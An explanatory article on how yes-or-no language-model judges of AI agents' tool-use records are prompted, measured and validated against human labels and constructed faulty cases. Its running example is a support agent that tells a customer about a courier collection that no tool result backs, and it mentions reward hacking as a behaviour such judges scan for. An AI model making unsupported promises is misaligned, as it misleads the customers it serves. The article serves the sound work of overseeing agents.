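# Yes-or-no LLM judges of agent behaviour and how their prompts are validated

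## What a yes-or-no judge of agent behaviour does

A yes-or-no judge of agent behaviour is a large language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did and answers one question about it with yes or no. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a database search, a calendar or a payments system, in sequence to carry out a task. Developers want such judges because agents produce far more records than people can read, and because many questions about the records, such as whether a reply misled a customer, are hard to answer with ordinary code. The judge is usually an off-the-shelf model, made into a judge by a fixed text called the judge prompt. This prompt contains the instructions, a definition of the behaviour to look for, the format of the answer and sometimes a few worked examples.

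The method comes from chatbot testing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had language models compare and score chat answers. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also described biases, including a preference for long answers and for whichever answer came first. Researchers have since applied the method to agents' tool calls, where, according to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), correctness is structural rather than a matter of preference between fluent texts.

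### The record and the verdict

A customer tells an online shop's support agent that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, checks eligibility and issues a £40 refund. It then replies that the money is on its way and that a courier will collect the kettle tomorrow. The tool results support the refund but contain nothing about a courier.

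The full record of such a run, from the customer's message through every tool call and result to the final reply, is a trajectory, which some writers call a transcript or a trace. Mohammadi (2026), who built a simulated support desk much like this one in *trajectory-judge*, writes it as $\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a)$, where $g$ is the request, $a$ is the final reply, and each step $s_t$ consists of a thought, a tool call and the observation that came back. The shop can ask a judge, "Did the agent promise the customer something that no tool result supports?" For the kettle run the correct answer is yes. The judge flags a trajectory by answering yes, meaning that the fault is present, and clears it by answering no. As in medical testing, a "positive" result is one that indicates a problem.

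An agent's trajectory is distinct from its outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A check of the refund records would pass the kettle run, since the right sum went to the right person. Mohammadi's scoring also counts a correct refund followed by an invented promise as a correct outcome. To catch the invented promise about the courier, a person or a model has to compare the reply with the tool results.

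A judge can do that reading for a whole trajectory at once. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents a general-purpose judge template in the open-source framework Inspect Scout and gives a complete example. The default prompt assigns the model a role (an expert in transcript analysis), then presents the transcript with numbered messages, followed by the question. It then requests an explanation that cites message numbers and specifies a closing line containing yes or no. In the example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi, and the question is whether the assistant refused a request. The judge's explanation cites the refusal in the second message, and its closing line answers yes. The software converts that line into a true-or-false value and stores the explanation with a link to the message. Mohammadi's step-checking judge returns a verdict, the number of the step that went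 wrong, the type of fault, a stated confidence and a rationale. He warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided, so the rationale is better treated as a pointer for a human reader than as evidence.

The alternative is to judge one step at a time, giving the judge the task, the history so far and the step. This identifies exactly which step is at fault, and a judge that runs before the step is executed can prevent the fault. But errors accumulate over a run. If a judge clears 99% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86% chance of raising no alarm over a faultless run of 15 steps.

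### A stepwise prompt, taken apart

*JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes two full prompts for step judges, which are used to make training data. A small model works through a task, and a larger model judges each step before it runs. If a step is rejected, the larger model writes its own step to replace it. One prompt is for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps that the agent operates by writing Python code, and the other is for AutomationBench, a simulation of office software.

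The AppWorld prompt first assigns the model the role of judging "a student agent's proposed next step", so the judge evaluates one step at a time. It then describes how the student writes code and gets the output back, and which three calls list the available apps and their documentation. Without this description, the judge wouldn't know that the student could have looked up a parameter. The next sentence of the prompt explains what the judge will receive and what it must decide.

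The prompt then lists ten criteria under an instruction to be strict, and a step must satisfy every one that applies. The student has to read an interface's documentation before calling it, retrieve the context that the task refers to, take a logical next action, and carry values forward from earlier outputs. It must go through every item in a list, not just the first, and must not declare the task complete too early. It must also avoid duplicate calls, irrelevant actions and faulty code. The fifth criterion, which resembles the promise question, requires every parameter to come from the task, the documentation or earlier code and outputs, with no invented identifiers, tokens or email addresses. The criteria range from valid Python code, which a parser can check, to a logical next action, which no existing parser can.

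The fixed instructions end with the output format. For AppWorld, the judge must answer with exactly YES or NO. For AutomationBench, it must write YES or NO on the first line, followed by one sentence of justification. Because a language model generates text in order, a justification written after the verdict cannot have informed it, though the model may have reasoned before the visible answer began. Meridian Labs' template puts the explanation first and the answer last.

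A second text, the user prompt, has slots for the task, each completed step with its output, and the proposed step with the student's reasoning. It ends by repeating the question. The proposed step has no output because it has not run yet.

In this design, YES means that the step is acceptable and NO flags a problem, the reverse of the promise question. A single NO covers ten criteria, so it does not show which of them failed. Neither prompt contains a worked example or allows the judge to answer that it cannot tell.

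In one sample run, the student tried to log in to a music app with an email address without having read the login documentation, and the judge rejected the step. The judge was right to do so. When Hsieh and colleagues ran the rejected code anyway, to collect material on recovering from errors, the app rejected the parameter and required a username. But earlier in the same run, the judge had accepted a call that fetches the user's stored passwords, although the student had not looked up its documentation either. In a second run, the judge rejected a step containing the same call, citing the missing documentation as one reason, and the larger model's replacement step was that call on its own. The rejected step also had another fault, and the task prompt may have described the call in advance, which would excuse using it without looking it up. Even so, the judge treated the call unevenly, which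 is easy to see by reading the runs but would not show in an average.

For the promise question a prompt can be much shorter. A first draft might run:

> You will read the record of one support conversation, including every tool call and its result. Did the agent promise the customer something that no tool result supports? A promise is any statement that the company has done or will do a specific thing for the customer. A tool result supports it if the result reports the thing as done or scheduled, or quotes a policy that commits the company to it. Polite phrases such as "we hope to see you again" are not promises. Quote each promise and the tool result that supports it, if there is one. End with a line that contains only YES or NO.

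Most of the prompt defines the behaviour being judged. In ordinary English, "I have cancelled your subscription" is a report, not a promise, and without the prompt's third sentence two careful people could disagree about whether it counts as one. The prompt's author finds such gaps by comparing the draft's verdicts with labels, which are verdicts taken as correct.

### Where the verdicts go

Yes-or-no judges are most familiar from benchmarks, where the share of favourable verdicts becomes the agent's score, so a lenient judge raises it. The simplest judges only compare an agent's final answer with a known one. The prompt in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tells the judge not to solve the problem itself and to answer yes if the two answers match. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) has a judge decide from the trajectory whether the agent reached a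 given subgoal, without counting tool calls the agent merely implied. *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes a prompt that has the judge assess a whole trajectory and end with TRUE for success or FALSE for failure.

Behavioural audits examine what an agent did while working on a task. Evaluators call the judge a scanner and run it over saved transcripts. Meridian Labs gives the example of a question about reward hacking, where the model appears to solve the task but in a way its user did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute has a question about whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from finishing. NIST, the American standards agency, contributed to a joint paper with the institute and other evaluators that treats designing and validating a scanner as an iterative process. In these audits, a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to read, but a miss is worse because it usually goes unnoticed.

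When a judge's verdicts are used to select training data, people may never read them. Hsieh and colleagues tested this use separately from the rest of their JudgeMix method. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs, and it then completed 52.4% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. When the judge removed the steps it considered wrong from those runs before training, the model completed 59.2%. The gain confirms, as they conclude, that the judge is informative, but it doesn't measure how many good steps the judge removed or how many bad ones it kept. The full method also gives less weight in training to a larger model's example wherever the judge accepted the small model's own step.

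Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its runs, can use a judge's verdict as part of the reward. In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reward for a run includes a score for the final answer, given by a language model or by rules. This score also multiplies the reward for good planning, so a run whose answer scores zero gets no reward for its plan. An error in scoring the answer can therefore also distort the planning reward.

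### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 trajectories, and careful checking has established that 50 of them contain an unsupported promise. The base rate, the share of all cases with the behaviour, is 5%. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 90% of the trajectories that have the fault, and a specificity of 0.96, so it clears 96% of those that do not. A table of verdicts against labels, known as a confusion matrix, then looks like this:

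| | Promise unsupported | No such promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 (caught) | 38 (false alarms) | 83 |
| Judge clears | 5 (missed) | 912 (cleared) | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The verdict agrees with the label in 45 + 912 = 957 cases, an accuracy of 95.7%. A judge that never flags anything would score 95%, because it would be right about all 950 sound trajectories. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, gives a similar example of a "lazy judge" that passes everything and reaches 90%. It recommends making failure the positive class and looking at how the judge does on that class.

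Precision does so. It is the share of flagged cases in which the fault is real, here 45 of 83, or 54%. An employee who works through the flagged conversations will find nothing wrong in almost half of them. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot Se}{b \cdot Se + (1-b)(1-Sp)} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 0.54.$$

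The false alarms are many because the sound trajectories are many: 4% of 950 is nearly as large as 90% of 50.

Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge flags 8.3% of cases and the labels mark 5%. Two raters who answered at those rates without reading anything would both answer yes in 0.083 × 0.05 = 0.4% of cases and both no in 0.917 × 0.95 = 87.1%, which makes an expected agreement of 87.53%. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge fills:

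$$\kappa = \frac{0.957 - 0.8753}{1 - 0.8753} \approx 0.655.$$

The judge that never flags has a kappa of 0. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts before anyone uses their labels. The shop's judge would meet that threshold even with 38 of its 83 flags wrong, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a usable list of flags.

Precision and kappa also change with the base rate, even when the judge stays the same. The next table shows this with sensitivity fixed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.96.

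| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.0% | 50% | 95.7% | 0.86 |
| 5% | 95.7% | 95% | 54.2% | 0.655 |
| 1% | 95.9% | 99% | 18.5% | 0.30 |

This matters because test sets often contain a much higher share of faults than real traffic. Of Mohammadi's 400 trajectories, 300 are faulty. One of his judges, which sees only the request and the reply, flags 184 of the faulty trajectories and 33 of the 100 clean ones, so its precision is 85%. He calculates that its precision would be 9% if 5% of traffic were faulty. He reports sensitivity and specificity first because they do not depend on the share of faults in this way.

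The choice of which answer counts as positive makes as much difference. If the shop followed the convention of *JudgeMix* and called an acceptable trajectory positive, the same verdicts would give its judge a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.90 and a precision of 99.5% (912 out of 917).

All these rates are estimates from a sample. A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but the interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of traffic has faults, precision is 1.00 with no false alarms but 0.55 with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, so the number of cases checked matters as well as the result.

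### Four positions

People disagree about what would entitle the shop to rely on its judge, and there are four main views. The first is that trust has to start from human judgement, so the judge is good enough when its verdicts match those of experts on real trajectories that were not used to write the prompt. The second is that constructed cases are a better test, because whoever plants an invented promise in a clean run knows the correct verdict for both versions without relying on a labeller's opinion. The third is that a program should check whatever it can, such as whether the refund went through, and a language model should judge only the rest. The fourth is that a judge may be imperfect as long as somebody has measured its errors, because the shop can then estimate from 83 flags that there are about 50 faults. This view underlies work such as the statistical framework for assessing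 automated graders that the UK AI Security Institute announced in July 2025.

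## The case for starting from human labels

Somebody at the shop has to decide whether "I've passed this on to our team" counts as a promise, because the answer depends on what the shop is prepared to stand behind. Neither a tool result nor a better model can settle that. The judge is useful only so far as its verdicts match the ones that person would give. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluation, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hold this view. They teach a course on evaluation and describe their method in the FAQ *AI Evals*.

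Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who Validates the Validators?* that an unchecked judge should not be trusted, because it is a language model with the same faults as the models it grades. Small changes in the wording of its prompt can also alter its verdicts. They concede that only labelling every output by hand would check it completely, and that doing so would make the judge unnecessary. So a person labels a sample, and the prompt's author adjusts the prompt to bring the judge's verdicts closer to those labels.

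### From reading to labels

The work begins with reading real trajectories, without a scoring guide. Husain and Shankar advise collecting about 100 varied ones and reading at least the first 30 unaided, writing free-text notes on whatever looks wrong. A language model may then search the rest for similar cases, but its suggestions can bias the reader if they come earlier. The reader sorts the notes into kinds of failure, counts them, and stops when new trajectories no longer add a new kind or change an existing one. Husain and Shankar recommend that most companies give this job to one person who knows the customers and has the final word. At the shop, that could be the returns manager. In a blog summary of Husain's advice, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains that relying on one person keeps the judgments consistent, because several experts would apply different standards.

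The team then picks one failure. Many failures need no judge, because the agent's instructions never asked for the right behaviour and adding one line fixes them. Code can detect others. For the rest, Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure. They say the most common mistake is having one judge look for too many kinds of error. The AppWorld prompt does this, with ten criteria that all lead to the same NO.

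Suppose the manager's notes suggest that the agent invents promises. She labels 100 to 200 trajectories pass or fail for that failure alone and writes down her reason each time. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (Husain, 2024) recommends reasons detailed enough for a new employee to follow, since some of them will go into the prompt. She also needs at least 50 failures among the labels. If 5% of trajectories contain the failure, she would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen ones to find that many. Husain and Shankar therefore suggest searching for signs that accompany a rare fault, such as a particular sequence of tool calls. That saves reading, but faults with a recognisable sign may also be easier for the judge to catch. If so, the sample will overstate the judge's sensitivity.

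She then splits the labelled cases. Between 10% and 20% may appear in the prompt as worked examples, and the rest are divided evenly between a development set and a test set, each with 40% to 45% of the total. She sets the test set aside. Husain and Shankar would like 30 to 50 cases of each verdict in both sets. A hundred labels leave only about 20 failures in the test set, so each one the judge misses lowers its measured sensitivity by five points. Reaching 30 of each verdict in both sets takes about 135 labels.

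### A disagreement and the revision it forces

The draft prompt for the promise question is the shop's first version. The manager runs it on the development set and reads every case where the verdict differs from her label. In one of them, a customer's blender has arrived without its lid. The agent calls the replacement tool, which returns "request created, status pending", and tells the customer that a new lid is on its way. The manager labelled this a fault, because nobody had approved the request or checked the stock. The judge cleared it and quoted the tool result as support. The sentence at fault reads:

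> **Version 1.** A tool result supports it if the result reports the thing as done or scheduled, or quotes a policy that commits the company to it.

A pending request looks enough like a scheduled one for the judge's reading to be defensible. The manager keeps that sentence and closes the gap with a second one:

Version 2 adds this sentence: "A result that shows a request as created, received or pending supports only the statement that the agent has made the request."

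She runs version 2 on the whole development set, because fixing one error can cause others. The judge now flags the lid. It also flags a reply containing "your refund is being processed" when the refund is pending. She considers that wording accurate, so a third version will have to allow it.

In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) turned the workflow into instructions for coding agents. According to the copy reproduced in SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, when the judge misses a fault, the prompt's author should define the fault more firmly or add an example of the edge case. When the judge raises a false alarm, the author should clarify what is acceptable. The target is above 90% for both sensitivity and specificity, with a minimum of 80%. If both are low, the author should try a more capable model. If both stop improving before they reach the target, the question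 probably needs to be split.

The manager then measures the prompt on the test set once. A much lower score than on the development set may mean that the prompt fits the development cases too closely, or only that both sets are small. If she revises the prompt again, she needs a new test set for the next final measurement, because the old one has now influenced her.

Husain's example comes from Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns a plain-English question into a database query. The judge prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines and three worked examples with critiques from the company's expert, Phillip Carter. In one critique, Carter rejects a query meant to find the slowest trace because it returns the longest duration without showing which trace took that long. After three rounds of revision, Husain measured over 90% agreement between the judge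 and Carter on data that was about half failures.

That figure may be too high. In each round, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet that already contained the judge's critique and verdict, and Carter added his own. Some of the agreement could come from the judge's answers influencing Carter's. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) avoided this problem without extra work by hiding the judge's initial scores from the authors while they labelled.

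### EvalGen and criteria drift

The workflow assumes that the manager knows what she is looking for when she labels. Shankar and colleagues came to doubt this assumption while testing EvalGen, a tool they built to fit automatic checks to a person's grades.

EvalGen evaluates the outputs of a single prompt, which is a simpler object than an agent's trajectory. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria, and the user edits, deletes or adds to them. For each criterion GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either Python functions or judge prompts, that return true or false. While the candidates run, the user grades outputs with a thumb up or down. For each criterion EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, by the measure

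$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)},$$

where $C$ is the share of outputs graded bad that the check fails and $F$ is the share of outputs graded good that it fails. With a bad output as the positive case, $C$ is the sensitivity and $1-F$ the specificity. The formula is their harmonic mean, so a check can't make up for a very low value of one with a high value of the other.

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses its own criteria. They used two test systems, one that extracted facts from 84 doctor-patient calls and one that wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received 16 per test system and a list of criteria chosen by the researchers.

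| System | Tool | Checks | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calls | EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Medical calls | SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Having people choose the criteria led to fewer checks in both systems and caught more bad outputs in one. Neither tool produced reliable checks. The medical checks missed two thirds of the bad outputs, and the product checks failed 39% of the good ones. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4 did, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than their absolute scores.

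The user study had nine participants, all practitioners who had answered a Twitter post. Each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen with a prompt that extracts up to three well-known entities from a tweet. They liked EvalGen as a starting point, but their ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were. One of the two also admitted to failing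 outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. Writing a criterion down may not fix its meaning. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output. One thought EvalGen should reject "Nike" in the output if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted to keep the name and drop the symbol. Both got the same Python function, which searched for the symbol and matched only one participant's grades.

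Nine people in one short session can't show how long drift lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting to what the model happened to produce. A new model or prompt would start the process again. There is also anecdotal evidence from Honeycomb, where reading the judge's critiques made Carter realise that he had been inconsistent about certain edge cases.

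Drift turns early labels into errors. Suppose the manager at first treats "I've passed this on to our team" as politeness and labels such replies as sound. Sixty conversations later, she reads a complaint from a customer who waited a week for the team to call. The agent has no tool for contacting any team, so she decides the sentence is a promise, and therefore a fault. Her development set now has 21 cases labelled as faults and 21 labelled as sound, but four of the sound ones are faults by her new standard. A judge that applied this standard perfectly would flag 25 cases, and its specificity against the existing labels would be 17/21, or 81%, well short of the target. If she revised the prompt until the four apparent false alarms disappeared, she would be fitting the judge to a rule she had abandoned.

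She has to add the new rule to the prompt, then find and relabel the earlier cases it affects. She also has to relabel the affected cases in the test set, without seeing the judge's verdicts on them. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar also recommend reviewing at least 100 fresh trajectories, typically every two to four weeks, and after any significant change to the agent.

One objection is that labels are a poor standard of truth if they change as the labeller's criteria change. Shankar and colleagues raise this worry and ask whether a true set of labels exists. They propose grading outputs and revising the criteria together. That makes sense for deciding what the judge should look for, because a definition fixed in advance would have kept the manager's first, worse idea of a promise. It helps less when the shop wants to compare the rate of invented promises in March with the rate in September.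 Part of any change may come from the manager's revised definition, unless she relabels a sample of the March cases by the September rule.

### Yes or no against one to five

Husain and Shankar argue against having judges and labellers score from 1 to 5, which developers often want because they believe a score carries more information. In their view, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Husain adds that nobody knows what to do about a 3. A labeller who must answer yes or no has to decide what separates the two, and the prompt needs that same criterion. Where progress is gradual, Husain and Shankar would count separate checks, such as how many of five expected facts a reply includes.

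They also claim that a scale needs a larger sample than a yes-or-no label to show a real difference. This is doubtful as a general rule, because if people use a scale consistently, reducing it to two values discards information, and detecting the same improvement then takes more cases. The claim holds only where disagreement between raters outweighs the extra detail.

Severity is a harder problem for yes-or-no verdicts. An invented courier collection could waste a customer's afternoon, while an invented £400 refund could end in a legal dispute, yet both get the same YES. One EvalGen participant raised this problem, saying that some criteria must always hold while others may occasionally fail. Husain's sample labels show it too. He passes an assistant that cancels a flight without asking for confirmation, despite what he calls a critical oversight. He fails another that asks for account details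 without a secure identity check, again citing a critical oversight. Only the written critiques explain why one passes and the other fails.

Those critiques are part of the defence, since they record what the verdict leaves out. The other part is another yes-or-no question. Husain and Shankar's instructions for writing judge prompts, which Kortix reproduces, give the example of replacing one scale with two judges, one for "factually wrong" and one for "dangerously wrong". The shop could add a judge for unsupported promises that involve money. But that judge would need its own labels, and severe faults are usually rarer than mild ones, so the manager would have to search longer to find enough examples.

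Yes-or-no labels also hide which cases were borderline. If the manager could have labelled a conversation either way, its label still counts as much as an obvious one in the judge's error rates. A score would also let the shop flag everything rated 2 or worse in a quiet week and only the worst cases in a busy one, without changing the prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, has its judges return both a label, aligned or misaligned, and a rating from 1 to 9.

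For the promise question, yes or no is still the better choice. Each conversation either goes to an employee or doesn't, so someone has to set a cutoff anyway, and the labels can be used to test whether the judge applies the same one. Borderline conversations can go into the prompt as worked examples. According to the instructions on Kortix, the prompt should have two to four examples, and borderline ones are the most valuable, provided they come from the labels set aside for the prompt.

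### Leaving the revision to a program

A prompt optimiser automates the manager's revisions. It takes a prompt and a set of labelled cases, generates variants, runs each on the cases and keeps those whose verdicts best match the labels. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) describes several ways to search. EvoPrompt has a language model mutate prompts, as in biological evolution. GEPA has a model reflect on how a prompt performed and propose a better one. It can keep a prompt that does best on some cases even if its average is lower. HPSS, designed for judges, varies parts of the prompt such as the criteria, the scoring scale and the order of components. Another method selects the records that a person should label next, favouring varied ones on which the judge is uncertain. Prompt Duel Optimizer uses no human labels, so it depends on the quality of the model that compares the prompts.

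In 2024 Husain reported little success with optimisers such as DSPy, a software library that tunes prompts automatically, and revised his prompts by hand. He and Shankar now accept optimisers for final improvements, after a person has read some of the disagreements between the judge and the human labels. An optimiser adjusts the prompt to increase the judge's agreement with the existing labels, including any that are wrong. Rewording the prompt doesn't help if the judge never receives the tool result it needs, and an optimiser can't discover a kind of failure that nobody has labelled.

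With a small development set, the prompt can also come to fit the particular cases in the set, which Husain's slides for *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* list as a common pitfall. This can happen even if the optimiser copies no cases into the prompt, because choosing the best of many variants is enough. Suppose 50 prompts would each agree with the manager on 85% of all conversations, and all are run on the same 40 labelled cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will agree with her on 96% of those cases on average, and the best of ten on 93%. Both figures clear a 90% target, although each prompt would still agree with her on only 85% of all conversations. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller, but an optimiser may run hundreds or thousands of evaluations, so it has far more chances of a lucky score than a person revising by hand.

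Published work differs greatly in how well it guards against this. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tuned its agent judge on 20 samples that people had scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on several dimensions, using a DSPy optimiser that places labelled examples in the prompt. On 10 other samples scored the same way, average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. That is a fall from about four half-point disagreements per dimension to about three, which could easily be chance. The paper then used the tuned judge for all its remaining test questions.

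*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* used 540 human-labelled cases for tuning and held out another 108. It tuned the prompt on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and then ran the final version on both samples with that model and four alternatives. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels but was too expensive, so the paper chose Kimi K3. This is much stronger evidence than ten samples would give, but if the held-out figures helped decide among the five judges, the figure for the chosen judge is slightly optimistic.

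According to Kleinkop and colleagues, most evaluations of optimisers tune a prompt once against a fixed development set. Criteria drift makes such a set outdated. PromptOps instead repeats the optimisation as labelled history accumulates, with separate decisions about when to run it and which records to use. Measuring a repetition fairly requires test cases not used in earlier ones, so the manager has to keep labelling new cases.

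*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) takes the fitting further by using labelled cases to learn a soft prompt, a series of numerical vectors that a model receives alongside its ordinary text. The manager can read version 2 of her prompt and object to a sentence in it, but she can't do that with vectors, so only the test set can show her what the judge has learned.

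A test set also can't reveal the labeller's habitual mistakes, however many cases it has, because the same person labelled the development set. If the manager tends to overlook invented delivery dates, the labels in both sets will share that error, and a judge that also misses those dates will score well.

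## The case for constructed test cases

A constructed case is a trajectory or step that somebody has written, generated or edited so as to know the correct verdict in advance. Such cases are useful if, for example, the returns manager tends to overlook invented delivery dates when she labels runs. She can take a run in which the agent promised only a refund, add "it will reach your account by Thursday" to the reply, and check that no tool result mentions a date. She then knows that the correct verdict on the edited run is yes, even if she would have missed the invented date when labelling.

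Constructed cases also help when real faults are rare. The manager can edit 50 clean runs to add faults, rather than search at length for 50 real faults, and she can decide how many of the added faults involve money. Before the agent goes live, she can't search for real faults because there are no real conversations yet.

Real faulty conversations also differ from sound ones in several ways at once. They may be longer, with angrier customers. A judge that simply flagged long, angry conversations would agree with the manager's labels fairly often without comparing a single promise with a tool result. An edited run differs from its original only in the fault, which makes it possible to measure whether the judge responds to the fault itself:

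$$\text{paired discrimination} = \text{flag rate on faulty versions} - \text{flag rate on clean versions}.$$

Suppose someone edits 40 clean runs to add a fault to each, and the judge flags 36 of the edited versions and 10 of the originals. The judge's paired discrimination is the share of edited runs it flags minus the share of originals it flags, or 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. A judge that flags everything catches all 40 faults but scores zero, because it also flags all 40 originals. If every edited run is faulty and every original is clean, the measure equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

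*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement with human raters on a small validation set is weak evidence of how a judge will respond to realistic variations in its input. Constructed cases can include those variations deliberately, but the manager still has to decide first what counts as a promise.

### Pairs, rewrites and planted faults

The simplest constructed cases are handwritten pairs with the same tool results, in which one reply satisfies the criterion and the other violates it. For the blender lid, where the tool returned "request created, status pending", the manager can write "I've requested a new lid for you" and "A new lid is on its way". Under the sentence she added in version 2 of her prompt, the first should pass and the second should fail, so the pair tests whether the judge applies that sentence. However, she can only write faults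 that she thinks of.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate thousands of software tools and a judge to decide whether each simulated response is right for the call. The team wrote edge cases by hand, such as arguments of a subtly wrong type or fields that contradict each other, and revised the judge until it reliably caught each kind of error. In one example, a call requests figures for a period that starts after it ends. The simulated tool accepts the call, and the judge correctly marks the response as wrong. The judge was right on 680 of 698 test pairs of calls and responses (97%).

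That total combines two different sets. The first is 200 stress tests, many of which deliberately pair a call with a wrong response. Castellani and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the judge made 3 errors. The other 498 calls repeat examples already on file, so code can tell whether the response is right. The judge made 15 errors on these, so it was right 483 times. But the simulated tools had answered about 98% of those calls correctly, so a judge that accepted every response would have been right about 488 times. Nearly all the evidence that the judge detects faults therefore comes from the stress tests. Castellani and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0%, which apparently means that the judge never accepted a wrong response. If so, its sensitivity to faults was 100%, and all 18 errors were false alarms.

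A language model can produce cases faster than a person. The manager can give it a clean reply and ask for a version that should reverse the verdict while keeping the topic and structure. *Reliability Tests*, the documentation for software that Dev and colleagues built at RAND, an American research organisation, describes such a "label flip" as a rewrite that logically contradicts the original. But a contradiction may not reverse the verdict. Contradicting "I've refunded your £40" could produce "I haven't refunded your £40", which is false but promises nothing, so the answer to the promise question is still no. The manager's instruction therefore has to name the criterion, for example by asking for a commitment that none of the tool results supports.

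Other rewrites should leave the verdict unchanged. RAND lists extra blank lines, stray spaces, indented lines, paraphrases, and longer or shorter versions of the same content. A judge that clears "I've refunded £40 to your card" should also clear "The £40 is on its way back to your card". A judge that flags the invented courier should still flag it when the reply has extra blank lines. Longer versions are risky for the promise question, because a model told to add explanation may write that the money will arrive within five days. That is a new promise, so the case's label would be wrong.

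Someone who plants a fault in a correct trajectory can edit parts other than the reply. Suppose that in another run the agent booked a courier and told the customer so. Deleting the booking step leaves the reply unchanged, but the correct verdict changes from no to yes. A judge that relies on how careful the reply sounds can't distinguish the two runs. Mohammadi used fault injection to make the faulty runs in his simulated support desk. Early steps are harder to edit because later steps depend on them. If someone changes the price in the order record to £400 and the agent still refunds £40, the judge may flag the mismatch and miss the planted fault.

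*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls this approach gold-labelling by degradation. A program takes a reference answer, damages it in a controlled way and records the original as the better of the two, so nobody has to label anything. KC defines nine ways to damage a trajectory. *BabelJudge* tests judges that choose the better of two versions, so any kind of damage gives a usable label. A yes-or-no judge sees a single run, and the label has to be the correct answer to that judge's particular question. The last column below shows KC's edits applied to a kettle run whose reply promises only the £40 refund.

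| KC's edit | What changes | Unsupported promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt an argument | One value in a tool call is wrong | No, if the result still reports £40 |
| Swap a tool name | A call names another tool from the run | No, if the result still reports the refund |
| Insert an invented tool | A call to a tool that doesn't exist | No |
| Remove a required argument | A call is incomplete | No |
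| Add a spurious argument | A call contains a nonsense value | No |
| Drop an intermediate step | One step before the last disappears | Only if it held the support for the refund |
| Corrupt a tool result | The text of one result changes | Only if it is the refund result |
| End early | The run stops at its midpoint | Only if the reply survives the cut |
| Pad with steps | Redundant steps repeat at the end | No |

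The correct answer remains no after six of the nine edits. The shop can still use these edits, because a judge that flags the edited runs is reacting to bad work in general rather than to the promise. KC uses edits that are certain to make a run worse, and acknowledges that this leaves out subtler faults.

KC reports no results for trajectories. In a small trial on ordinary text, with ten reference answers per language, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. When the damaged answer was padded with repeated sentences, the model preferred it in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones.

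### The Judge Reliability Harness

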